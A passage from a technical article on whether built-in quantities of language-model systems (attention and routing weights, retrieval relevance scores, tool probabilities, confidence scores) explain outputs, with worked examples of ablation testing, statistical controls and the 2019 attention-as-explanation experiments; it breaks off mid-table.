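# Routing weights, relevance scores, tool probabilities and confidence scores as explanations of AI behaviour

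## What these quantities are and why they look like explanations

A system built on a language model computes many numbers while producing an output, and a few of them have names that sound like reasons: attention weights, routing weights, relevance scores, tool-selection probabilities and confidence scores. The system produces these built-in quantities whenever it runs, whereas most explanation methods compute something extra after the output exists. People who want to know why a system gave a certain answer often look at the built-in quantities first because they are already available. Whether any of them is the reason for the answer depends on what it measures and how the system then uses it, and they differ considerably in both.

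### From a prompt to token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred runs.

Within one run, the model turns every token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most current language models descend from the Transformer, the design in *Attention Is All You Need* by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), which had stacks of six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Each layer adds its result to the vector that came in, so the old content travels on alongside the new. The vector at any given stage is the hidden state. After the last layer the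 model converts the hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax converts logits into positive numbers that sum to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10, because the result depends only on the differences between the logits. Several of the quantities below are computed with softmax and share this property.

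### Attention weights and routing weights

Attention is the step by which information moves between token positions. In "the cat slept because it was tired", the vector for "it" needs something from the vector for "cat". Each position i produces a query vector qᵢ, and each position j offers a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The match between query and key sets the attention weight, and the weights then blend the values:

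αᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and the division keeps the scores from growing too large. Each such calculation is called an attention head. The Transformer of Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in every attention layer, each with its own weights, so every head in every layer has a separate number for how much "it" attends to "cat".

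Each layer also passes the vector at every position through a second, ordinary network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many separate ones, the experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built such layers with up to thousands of experts. Current models also run only a small share of their experts at a time: Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, lists Kimi K2 with 384 experts per layer, of which eight run for a token, and GPT-OSS-120B with 128, of which four run. A small component called the router gives every expert a score for the token at hand and keeps the k highest. The layer's output is then

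y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts,

where x is the hidden state, Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from it, and gᵢ(x) is that expert's routing weight.

Models compute g from the router's scores in different ways, which matters when comparing logs. Shazeer and colleagues applied softmax to the selected experts alone, so their weights sum to one. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) defines the weight by a softmax over all experts, so the selected experts' weights may sum to less than one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a router that scores each expert separately and rescales the scores of the selected ones. It also adds a correction to each score to even out the experts' workload, and this correction affects which experts run but not the weights they get. An expert can therefore enter the sum partly because few other tokens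 had been routed to it. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token and, in Li's formula, carry no routing weight.

Attention weights and routing weights are both multipliers in the middle of the computation. Each scales a vector, which then goes on to the next step, so these weights are more plainly part of the computation than the other quantities in the group. But a weight is only one factor in a product. Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.6 and outputs a vector of length 1, and another has a weight of 0.3 and outputs a vector of length 5. The second expert has half the weight but adds two and a half times as much to the layer's output (1.5 against 0.6).

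### Relevance scores

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents before it answers. One component, the retriever, fetches them; a language model, the generator, answers with the documents in its prompt. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of a hundred words each. An embedding model turns every passage into a vector d and the question into a vector q, and training brings the vectors of questions close to those of passages that answer them. The relevance score is a measure of similarity between the two, commonly the inner product:

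s(q, d) = q · d = Σᵢ qᵢ dᵢ

*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) notes that some systems use the distance between the vectors instead. Either way, the retriever sorts the passages by score and returns the top few.

In the plainest design, which *RAGSmith* (2025) calls "vanilla RAG", the relevance score determines which passages enter the prompt but is not passed to the generator. The system pastes the top passages and the question into one prompt. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, write the generator as a function of the question and the set of documents, without the scores. A passage that scored 0.91 and one that scored 0.62 both arrive as plain text, and at most their order reflects the ranking.

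The original design was different, and anyone who takes their picture of the technique from the 2020 paper will misplace the number. Lewis and colleagues turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax, ran the generator with each passage separately, and averaged the results:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) · p(answer | question, passage)

In that design, the relevance score was a multiplier, much like a routing weight. In the standard design, the score is used only to select passages before the generator starts.

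### Tool-selection probabilities

An agent is a language model that can act through tools: a web search, a calculator, a program that issues refunds. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, describe a tool as a name, a description, a list of parameters and a piece of executable code. The name, description and parameters go into the prompt as text. When the model writes a tool call, it does so token by token like any other text; the surrounding program runs the code, appends the result to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The tool-selection probability is the probability of the tool's name at the point where the call begins. For a name made of tokens t₁ to tₙ that is

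P(tool) = p(t₁ | prompt) · p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) · … · p(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Looking only at the probability of the first token in a tool's name can mislead. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool list in which get_weather, get_news, get_stock_price and get_directions all begin with the same token. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.6, split equally among the four tools, and send_email has a probability of 0.4. Each of the four then has a probability of 0.15, so send_email is the most probable tool on the list. But a model that always writes the most probable next token will begin with "get" and call one of the other four.

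A tool probability expresses the model's decision as a number. Saying that an agent called the weather tool because that tool had a probability of 0.97 therefore only restates the decision. The causes of the 0.97 are in the prompt and the hidden states. Wu and colleagues could switch many tool calls by adding a vector to the hidden state before the model had written any of the tool's name.

### Confidence, computed and stated

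Token-probability confidence is a summary of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compares two versions for an answer a of L tokens:

sum score = Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | question, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

average score = (1/L) × sum score

Summing the log probabilities of an answer's tokens penalises long answers, which averaging avoids. Converted back from logarithms, four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each score 0.66 by the sum and 0.9 by the average. On a multiple-choice question, Phalod scores every option from its tokens' log probabilities, applies softmax across the options, and takes the highest resulting probability as the confidence. For free text, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the mean probability of the answer's tokens.

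These numbers can mislead in two ways. First, softmax across the options preserves only their relative probabilities, so a model that gave all four options a tiny probability can still show a confidence of 0.95 in one of them. Second, a token probability applies to a particular wording rather than to the claim it expresses. "Canberra" and "the capital is Canberra" make the same claim but split the probability between them, so a model can give each phrasing of an answer a low probability even when the phrasings together receive almost all of it.

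Stated confidence is the model's answer when a user or developer asks how sure it is, such as "73%" or "almost certain". Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, attribute its popularity to the fact that most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities. It is only loosely a built-in quantity, since the system produces it only on request. The model writes "73%" by the same process as every other token, and a figure written after the answer cannot have helped produce that answer. Both may still depend on the same hidden states, which is why the figure can be informative. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence and confidence based on token probabilities are not interchangeable, so a dashboard that labels both "confidence" hides a difference between them.

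### Why they read like reasons

These numbers look like explanations partly because each is attached to something with a name, such as "Expert 12", "the returns policy, page 3" or "the calculator". People cite things like these when they explain a decision, unlike a hidden state of several thousand numbers. The terms "attention", "expertise", "relevance" and "confidence" also suggest a person who has reasons, though engineers use them for arithmetic operations that only loosely resemble the human versions.

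The founding papers encouraged people to treat these quantities as explanations. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed examples of heads that seemed to follow sentence structure. Shazeer and colleagues reported that experts tend to become highly specialised by syntax and meaning. Lewis and colleagues said an advantage of retrieval systems is that people can inspect the knowledge they draw on. None of these claims was unreasonable. Anyone can indeed open the retrieved documents, but it does not follow that a document's score measures how much the document affected the output.

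Softmax makes any set of scores add up to one, so weights of 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12 look like a division of credit even when the underlying scores distinguish nothing of importance. An attention head's weights must add up to one even when there is no useful position to draw on. In mixture-of-experts models, the distribution also partly reflects engineering needs. Shazeer and colleagues found that the router kept favouring the same few experts, so they added terms to the training objective that pushed the experts towards equal use.

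Convenience may matter more than any of this. The system has already computed the number, so reading it takes no extra run. The alternative is to remove parts one at a time and see what changes. OLMoE, a small open model among those Engmann and colleagues examined, runs eight experts in each of its sixteen layers for every token. Testing each of these 128 expert computations separately takes 128 additional runs for a single token.

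### Taking part, having influence, predicting correctness

Someone who offers one of these numbers as an explanation may be making any of three claims: that the number takes part in the computation, that it tracks causal influence (how much the output changes when part of the system or its input is removed or altered), or that it predicts whether the output is right.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant how long they have to return a jacket. The retriever fetches the current returns policy (relevance score 0.84), which allows thirty days, and an old forum post (0.61), which mentions fourteen. The assistant answers "fourteen days", with a token-probability confidence of 0.96. The relevance scores contributed to this answer, because the retriever used them to select both texts for the prompt, but they did not track how much each text influenced it. Without the policy the answer is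 still fourteen days, but without the post it becomes thirty. The post's influence did not make the answer right, and the confidence of 0.96 gave no warning that it was wrong. If the shop then asked the assistant how sure it was and got "30%", that figure would flag the mistake even though it played no part in producing the answer.

Faithfulness is about influence. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output, whether or not anyone finds it convincing. Researchers test this by ablation, which means removing or silencing a component or an input and measuring the effect. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) applies ablation to an agent's tools. Its score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with all the evidence in the prompt, minus the same average with one tool's evidence removed. In a worked example, removing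 the retrieved document lowers the average from −0.13 to −2.69, or the typical token probability from 0.88 to 0.07, which means the document heavily influenced the answer. The paper notes that the score measures support for the answer the model gave, whether or not that answer is correct.

Other measures test how well a score tracks correctness. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so about 80 per cent of answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score can do well on both measures even if it had no influence on the answer. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) trains a classifier on routing patterns, among other signals, to flag tokens that are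 likely to be false. The patterns are useful for this if they look different when the model is wrong, even if they didn't cause the error.

### Observing and intervening

All the quantities in this group are observations, numbers recorded when the system ran. Claims about influence are about what would have happened if something had been different. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability research regularly draws claims about influence from observations alone. They use a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next rung up. The lowest rung covers whether A correlates with B, the middle rung whether changing A changes B, and the top rung whether changing A would have changed B for this particular input.

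In their running example, the activity in some layer predicts with high accuracy whether a model will refuse a request. The layer may be producing the refusal, but it is equally possible that an earlier layer encodes some other concept that drives both the activity and the refusal. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by observation alone, but they can by changing the activity and checking whether the refusals change.

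The same ambiguity arises in retrieval. In a system's logs, the answer might agree with the top-ranked document nine times out of ten. The generator may be relying on that document. Or the questions may concern well-known facts, which are easy both to retrieve and to recall from training, and the model would have given the same answers without any retrieved documents. The logs look the same in both cases, and the only way to tell them apart is to remove the document and see whether the answer changes.

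Skipping this step is especially tempting with attention and routing weights because their formula is known exactly. The formula shows what a weight does to the output of its own layer. But the old hidden state also bypasses that layer, another head or expert may supply the same information, and dozens of later layers process the result before the model produces a token. The effect of changing a weight on the final output therefore has to be measured. According to Engmann and colleagues, researchers have treated attention weights, saliency maps (which mark the input features to which an output is most sensitive) and routing statistics as predictions of what an intervention would do, but have seldom run the intervention.

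More logging would not help, because logs are observational data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data leave the effects of interventions undetermined. The proof does not rule out determining those effects with additional assumptions about how the system works, and a known architecture supplies some of these. But any conclusion would then depend on those assumptions, which a logged weight of 0.61 does not contain.

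## How to test whether a quantity tracks causal influence

To test whether a logged number tracks causal influence, a tester changes one part of the system at a time, reruns the system, and checks whether changing the parts with the largest numbers alters the output most. The result depends on how the tester words the claim and on the choice of unit, intervention, outcome, comparison and statistics, so two careful testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same expert or document. Testers should settle these choices before the first run, because anyone who has seen the results can usually find a version of the claim that fits them.

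### The claim and its unit

Engmann and colleagues test a claim that a result could contradict, unlike "routing weights explain the output". They count a routing number as valid at the token level if, among the experts that run for a token, a higher number predicts a larger rise in loss when the tester removes that expert. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it rises as the prediction gets worse. At each sampled token, they measure the change in loss from removing only the highest-ranked expert, then subtract the change from removing only the lowest-ranked one. If the routing number is valid, these differences should be reliably positive.

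A tester can likewise predict that removing the document with the highest relevance score will lower the probability of the answer more than removing the one with the lowest. Registering the prediction before the test makes it harder to adjust later. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) fixed their hypotheses about six groups of experts, and the threshold each group had to meet, before they measured the effect of removing any group.

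The claim must also specify whether it covers one token, one answer or a whole corpus. An expert's weight at one token could track influence when its average weight over a million tokens does not, or the reverse. Averages can also hide effects. If an expert raises the probability of the answer by 0.2 on half the questions and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, its average effect is zero even though it changes the probability on every question. Explaining a single decision therefore requires a test on individual decisions.

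### The intervention

Zero ablation, the crudest intervention, sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, which removes information specific to the current input. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls all three total ablations, because the replacement carries no information about the current input. Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names, which preserves most of the context. A tester can also mask an expert in the router and renormalise the remaining weights so that they sum to one. For documents, the usual intervention is to delete the text from the prompt.

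A small example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose three experts, A, B and C, run for a token. No layers follow theirs, and the readout is linear, so the logits are a weighted sum of what the experts contribute. The outcome is the margin: the logit of the model's answer minus the logit of the runner-up. As long as the margin is positive, the model keeps its answer. The experts' weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and per unit of weight they push the margin by 0.2, 2.0 and −3.0. The margin is then

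0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (−3.0) = 0.12 + 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.42

| Expert | Weight | Push per unit of weight | Contribution | Margin after setting it to zero | Margin after masking it and renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| C | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.30 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Expert A has the most weight, but setting it to zero changes the margin least. Setting B to zero makes the margin negative, so the model switches to the runner-up. C has a sixth of A's weight but two and a half times A's influence on the margin, in the opposite direction.

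Masking A and renormalising divides the remaining weights, 0.3 and 0.1, by their sum of 0.4, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The margin becomes 0.75 × 2.0 − 0.25 × 3.0 = 0.75. Masking A therefore raises the margin by 0.33, while setting it to zero lowers the margin by 0.12.

Both calculations are correct. Zeroing removes A's contribution and leaves the others unchanged, whereas renormalising also gives A's weight to B and C, so it compares A with its replacements. In general, masking an expert with weight g and push p changes a margin M to (M − gp) / (1 − g), which is lower than M only if p exceeds M. Because the weights sum to one, M is the weighted average of the three pushes. A's push of 0.2 is below the average of 0.42, so the margin rises when its weight goes to the other two.

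Mean ablation can give yet another result. If A's average output would add 0.5 to this margin per unit of weight, replacing A's actual output with that average raises the margin to 0.60, because the actual output added less than the average would. In a working model, masking can also bring in a new expert. Salomone and colleagues mask experts before the router chooses, so it selects the next-ranked expert instead.

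The example also shows why the claim must specify whether influence has a sign. Engmann and colleagues compare the highest-weight expert with the lowest, which here means A with C. Removing A lowers the answer's score by 0.12 and removing C raises it by 0.30, so the signed difference is +0.42 and counts in favour of the weights. By absolute size, A's effect is smaller than C's, so the same token counts against them. The comparison leaves out B, the most influential of the three.

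### The outcome

With only two candidate answers, a margin m corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). The original answer has a probability of 0.60, which falls to 0.57 when only A is set to zero, falls to 0.46 when only B is, and rises to 0.67 when only C is. Task accuracy changes only when B is removed, because only that removal changes the answer. Small effects therefore don't show up in accuracy unless the sample is large, but they do show up in loss and probability, even when no answer changes. Salomone and colleagues scored the same removals in several ways and found that the conclusions depended on the measure.

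The tester must also decide whether to track the model's own answer or the correct one. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with the full model's, which measures influence. *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the logits of the correct answer's tokens, because its aim is a retriever that finds useful passages. In the shop example, the forum post led the assistant to the wrong answer, so this measure would give the post a negative score, whereas a test of influence should give it a high score.

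If the model writes a new answer each time the tester removes documents, the tester compares the probabilities of different sentences. Randl and colleagues avoid this by generating the answer once, with all the documents in the prompt. They then remove some documents and measure the probability of each token in that answer, given the original tokens before it.

### Random removals of equal size

Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, so a drop in performance does not by itself show that the removed part was important for the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, handle this with a random control. They were testing circuits, sets of components that seem to carry out a particular task. For each circuit they also removed a random set from the rest of the model, with the same number of components of each type, and calculated

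necessity = (accuracy after random removal − accuracy after circuit removal) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model scores 80 per cent, and its score falls to 70 after a random removal of the same size as the circuit and to 50 after the circuit's removal, the necessity is 0.25. Comparing only with the intact model would attribute all 30 lost points to the circuit, although the random removal also causes a loss of 10.

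For a claim about one particular behaviour, removing another task's circuit is a more demanding control than random removal, because a component that passes the random control may be important for everything the model does. Li and Subramani also made this comparison. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and layer networks, removing a task's own circuit hurt that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on how they had found the circuits.

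With documents, the random control should match the amount of text as well as the number of passages. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic ways of hiding evidence in long documents. Masking every match for a key phrase changed at least as many answers as a more careful method, but it covered three times the area, so part of its effect could come from hiding more of the page.

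### Effect sizes, multiple tests and null results

A test produces a list of differences, one for each token or answer. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation. If removing the higher-ranked expert raises the loss by 0.02 more on average than removing the lower-ranked one, with a standard deviation of 0.10, then d is 0.2. If the differences also roughly follow a bell curve, the higher-ranked expert matters more at about 58 per cent of tokens, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Even a real effect of this size can therefore be a poor guide to any single output.

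A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95 per cent of repeated samples. For small effects in paired data, the interval is about d ± 1.96/√n, where n is the number of pairs. Engmann and colleagues used 200 token positions per test, which gives roughly ±0.14. With that margin, an estimate of 0.02 has an interval from −0.12 to 0.16. This is good evidence against an effect of 0.5 but little evidence for or against an effect of 0.1. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 1,500 positions.

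Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. With twenty independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This reduces false alarms but makes real effects harder to detect. With 200 pairs, the estimated d must reach about 0.22 to pass, so a modest effect may exist even when the result is not significant. Engmann and colleagues therefore concluded only that the statistics they tested had no reliably positive effect, not that the effects were zero.

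A positive control helps to distinguish a missing effect from a weak test. The tester runs the same procedure on a case where an effect should appear. For retrieval, the tester can, for example, put an invented fact into a single document and ask the model about it. The model cannot know the fact from training, so deleting the document should change the answer. If the procedure misses this effect, it cannot be used to support a null result in other cases.

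The control has to test the step in doubt. Salomone and colleagues ran their procedure on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which earlier work had found separate groups of experts for languages and tasks. They report that the routing patterns again formed these groups. This supports their way of identifying groups, but gives weaker support for the removals, which are the causal part of the test. They also note that they had no negative control, a case where the procedure should find nothing. A simple one is to shuffle the logged numbers among the experts or documents and repeat the analysis.

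### Redundancy

A precise null result can still mislead when two parts of the system do the same job. Suppose the shop's policy page and its help page both state that returns close after thirty days. The assistant gives that answer with a probability of 0.9 if it has either page or both, and 0.2 if it has neither. Deleting one page leaves the probability at 0.9, but deleting both lowers it by 0.7. A tester who removes only one document at a time would wrongly conclude that the answer depends on neither.

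The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, handles this by averaging a document's contribution over every order in which the documents could arrive. If the policy page comes first, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 and the help page adds nothing. If the help page comes first, it gets the 0.7 and the policy page gets nothing. Each page's average is 0.35, and together they account for the full 0.7. For n documents, the value for document i is

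φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other documents, |S| is the number of documents in S, and v is the probability of the answer given a subset.

An exact calculation for n documents needs 2ⁿ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten documents and over a million for twenty. Randl and colleagues therefore run at most ten times as many subsets as there are documents, and average repeated estimates from that sample. Xu and colleagues remove random subsets of passages and fit a regression that predicts the outcome from which passages were present. Each passage's coefficient is its score. An ordinary regression on all four subsets of the two shop pages also gives each page 0.35. But it predicts a probability of 1.075 when both pages are present, because it adds their contributions even though they overlap.

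The Shapley value has a similar blind spot, since it compresses quite different situations into the same number:

| How the two documents combine | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Drop from removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both state the same fact | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Each adds separate support | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The answer needs both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

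A shop that wants to know the effect of taking down one page needs to measure the drop from removing it. An auditor dividing up responsibility might prefer the Shapley value. Reporting both, along with the effect of removing pages together, shows which of these situations applies.

Real documents often repeat facts. Yuan and colleagues studied questions about long reports from an existing benchmark and found that 19.5 per cent relied on a fact that the document also stated outside the passages listed as evidence. The true share is probably higher, because a language model did the original annotation and human reviewers later found some copies it had missed. The researchers then took questions with copies that a model had answered correctly and masked the listed evidence. Depending on the model, 76 to 94 per cent of the answers stayed correct. When they masked every known copy, only 20 to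 53 per cent stayed correct. So for 41 to 56 per cent of the answers, masking only the listed evidence would have hidden a real dependence on the fact. These figures come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the gap is large for all four models.

Testers can reduce the problem by searching for copies and masking them together. For three of the models, masking automatically detected copies closed 78 per cent of the gap between masking one passage and masking them all. Yuan and colleagues also point out that, even with better detection, if two passages state the same fact, masking either or both cannot show which one the model used.

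Removing one component of a network can understate how much it was contributing, because other components may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads and found similar compensation in several model families. It was incomplete, varied a great deal between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected.

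Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent self-repair is the loss of opposition that existed before the ablation. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found components that opposed the main signal in normal operation, roughly in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes this opposition. Suppose a neuron directly adds 5 to the margin and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the neuron lowers the margin by 3, which understates its direct contribution but correctly measures its net effect on the output. Claims about causal influence concern that net effect, so if the explanation holds more widely, self-repair is a smaller problem for them than for attempts to describe what each component does.

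### Inputs the model never meets

Ablation can put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, so the output might reflect how the model handles nonsense rather than how it normally works. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the removal of information the model needed, from spoofing, the addition of false or contradictory information. The tester wants to measure the effect of deletion, but spoofing can also make the output worse.

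Zero is often a poor stand-in for "no information". Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero moves it past both the neutral value and its normal value for the false statement. Ahmad and colleagues put such interventions on a scale where +1 is the normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. On this scale, zero ablation puts the neuron at −2, while mean ablation would put it near 0 if the average over the data were close to 2. Both are called "removing" the neuron, but they change its value by very different amounts.

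*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that substituting values from other inputs can still produce abnormal internal states. If normal states fill a circle of radius r centred on the origin, combining the horizontal coordinate of (r, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r). This point is r√2 from the centre, outside the circle, although each coordinate is normal on its own. The paper calls the result harmless if later layers ignore the abnormal part, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model does not otherwise use. In the pernicious case, an intervention can produce exactly the predicted answer in a way the model normally would not.

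One response is to choose a less disruptive replacement value. Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones. They tested it on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1 per cent of the effect of zero ablation and 33.0 per cent of the effect of mean ablation. Because all three methods remove the same information about the input, Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing, which would mean that most of the effect zero ablation measured in this task was an artefact.

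In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how serious the wrong-route problem is. They planted in four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so they knew which interventions worked only by activating those pathways. Measuring how far an altered state lay from normal states did not identify these cases. On one task, two standard distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. A test that forced later neurons back into their normal ranges worked much better, except when the planted pathway kept every neuron within its normal range.

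In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30 per cent for one method on a grammar task. That method uses an optimiser to search for an intervention that works, and such searches often found the hidden route in the models with planted pathways. Zeroing an expert or deleting a document involves no search, so it is probably less likely to work through an abnormal route, though Liu and Chen did not test those interventions. Their result also warrants some caution about optimal ablation, which searches for a value that preserves the model's behaviour and might find one that uses such a route.

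How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer who plans to delete an expert wants to know what the model does without it, however unusual the resulting state. Someone who claims that the model normally relies on the expert needs more evidence, such as the same result under both zero and mean ablation. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. The objection applies less to deleting a document from a prompt, because a prompt with four documents is as ordinary as one with five.

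### Wording the result

The wording of the conclusion should match the intervention. In the framework of Joshi and colleagues, an ablation supports a statement such as "removing these experts changes the answers on the prompts we tested", but not "these experts are the mechanism", because other parts of the network may be able to produce the same behaviour. An intervention that produces a behaviour shows that the altered part is sufficient for it, but not that the part is necessary. An effect on one set of prompts also does not establish an effect on others.

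Joshi and colleagues used language models to compare 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger causal claims than the evidence supported, often because of words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The classification is rough because the models agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was, and because some of these phrases are conventions of the field.

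A claim that a particular expert was necessary for a particular answer belongs on the top rung of the causal ladder. A tester can rerun a language model on the same prompt with a single change, which nobody can do with a patient who has already taken a drug, but Joshi and colleagues require the claim to specify what stays fixed. In the example of the three experts, the margin without A is 0.30 if the other weights stay fixed and 0.75 if they adjust, so "A supported this answer" is true on one reading and false on the other.

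## Attention weights and the dispute over reading them as explanations

Attention was the first built-in quantity that researchers tested this way. It came into use in the mid-2010s, before the Transformer, as an addition to recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary. A typical text classifier of the time had one attention layer, close to the output. The network turned each word into a hidden state, attention gave each hidden state a weight, and a small final layer classified the weighted sum. Papers often displayed the weights as a heat map, and readers took the darkest words as the reason for the classification. Two research groups independently tested this interpretation in 2019, and a third soon responded to one of them.

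### The 2019 experiments

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested this on ten datasets, including film reviews, hospital records and question answering, mainly with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions.

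They deleted each word in turn, ranked the words by how much the prediction moved, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets and classes. On IMDb film reviews it was about 0.3, meaning the rankings agreed on roughly 65 per cent of word pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Attention agreed about as weakly with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in each word. Tau counts every word, so the order of hundreds of irrelevant words may have lowered it. But the same noise should have lowered the agreement between deletion and gradients, which was considerably higher on nearly every dataset.

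For the other test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights but not the hidden states. In one film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" in "what a waste of time", and the model gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. When they shuffled the weights at random, the score moved by a median of 0.006. They then used an optimiser to search for weights as different as possible from the originals that would move the score by no more than 0.01. For this review, it found weights that were concentrated on "was" and still gave a score of 0.01. Every dataset contained many texts that allowed such a substitution, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words.

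Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention ranks the hidden states it weights by their importance to the output, however those states relate to the original words. They set one weight to zero, renormalised the rest and reran the final layer of classifiers with five or ten classes. Removing the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84.2 to 89.6 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though these models attended to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text.

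Redundancy could explain part of this, since several sentences of a question about sport may each reveal the topic. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed weights cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model's predicted class changed. Ranking by attention often required fewer removals than a random ranking. Ranking by gradient did better still. In all 16 models whose hidden states drew on surrounding text, the gradient ranking beat the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it lost on. They concluded that attention predicts importance "noisily".

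Both papers found that attention did much better when the network processed each word separately. To see why, suppose the score of "what a waste" is a weighted sum of contributions from three hidden states, and a negative score means a bad review.

| How the network processes words | Push of "what" | Push of "a" | Push of "waste" | Score with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Score with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
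|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0 | 0 | −5 | −4.00 | −0.50 |
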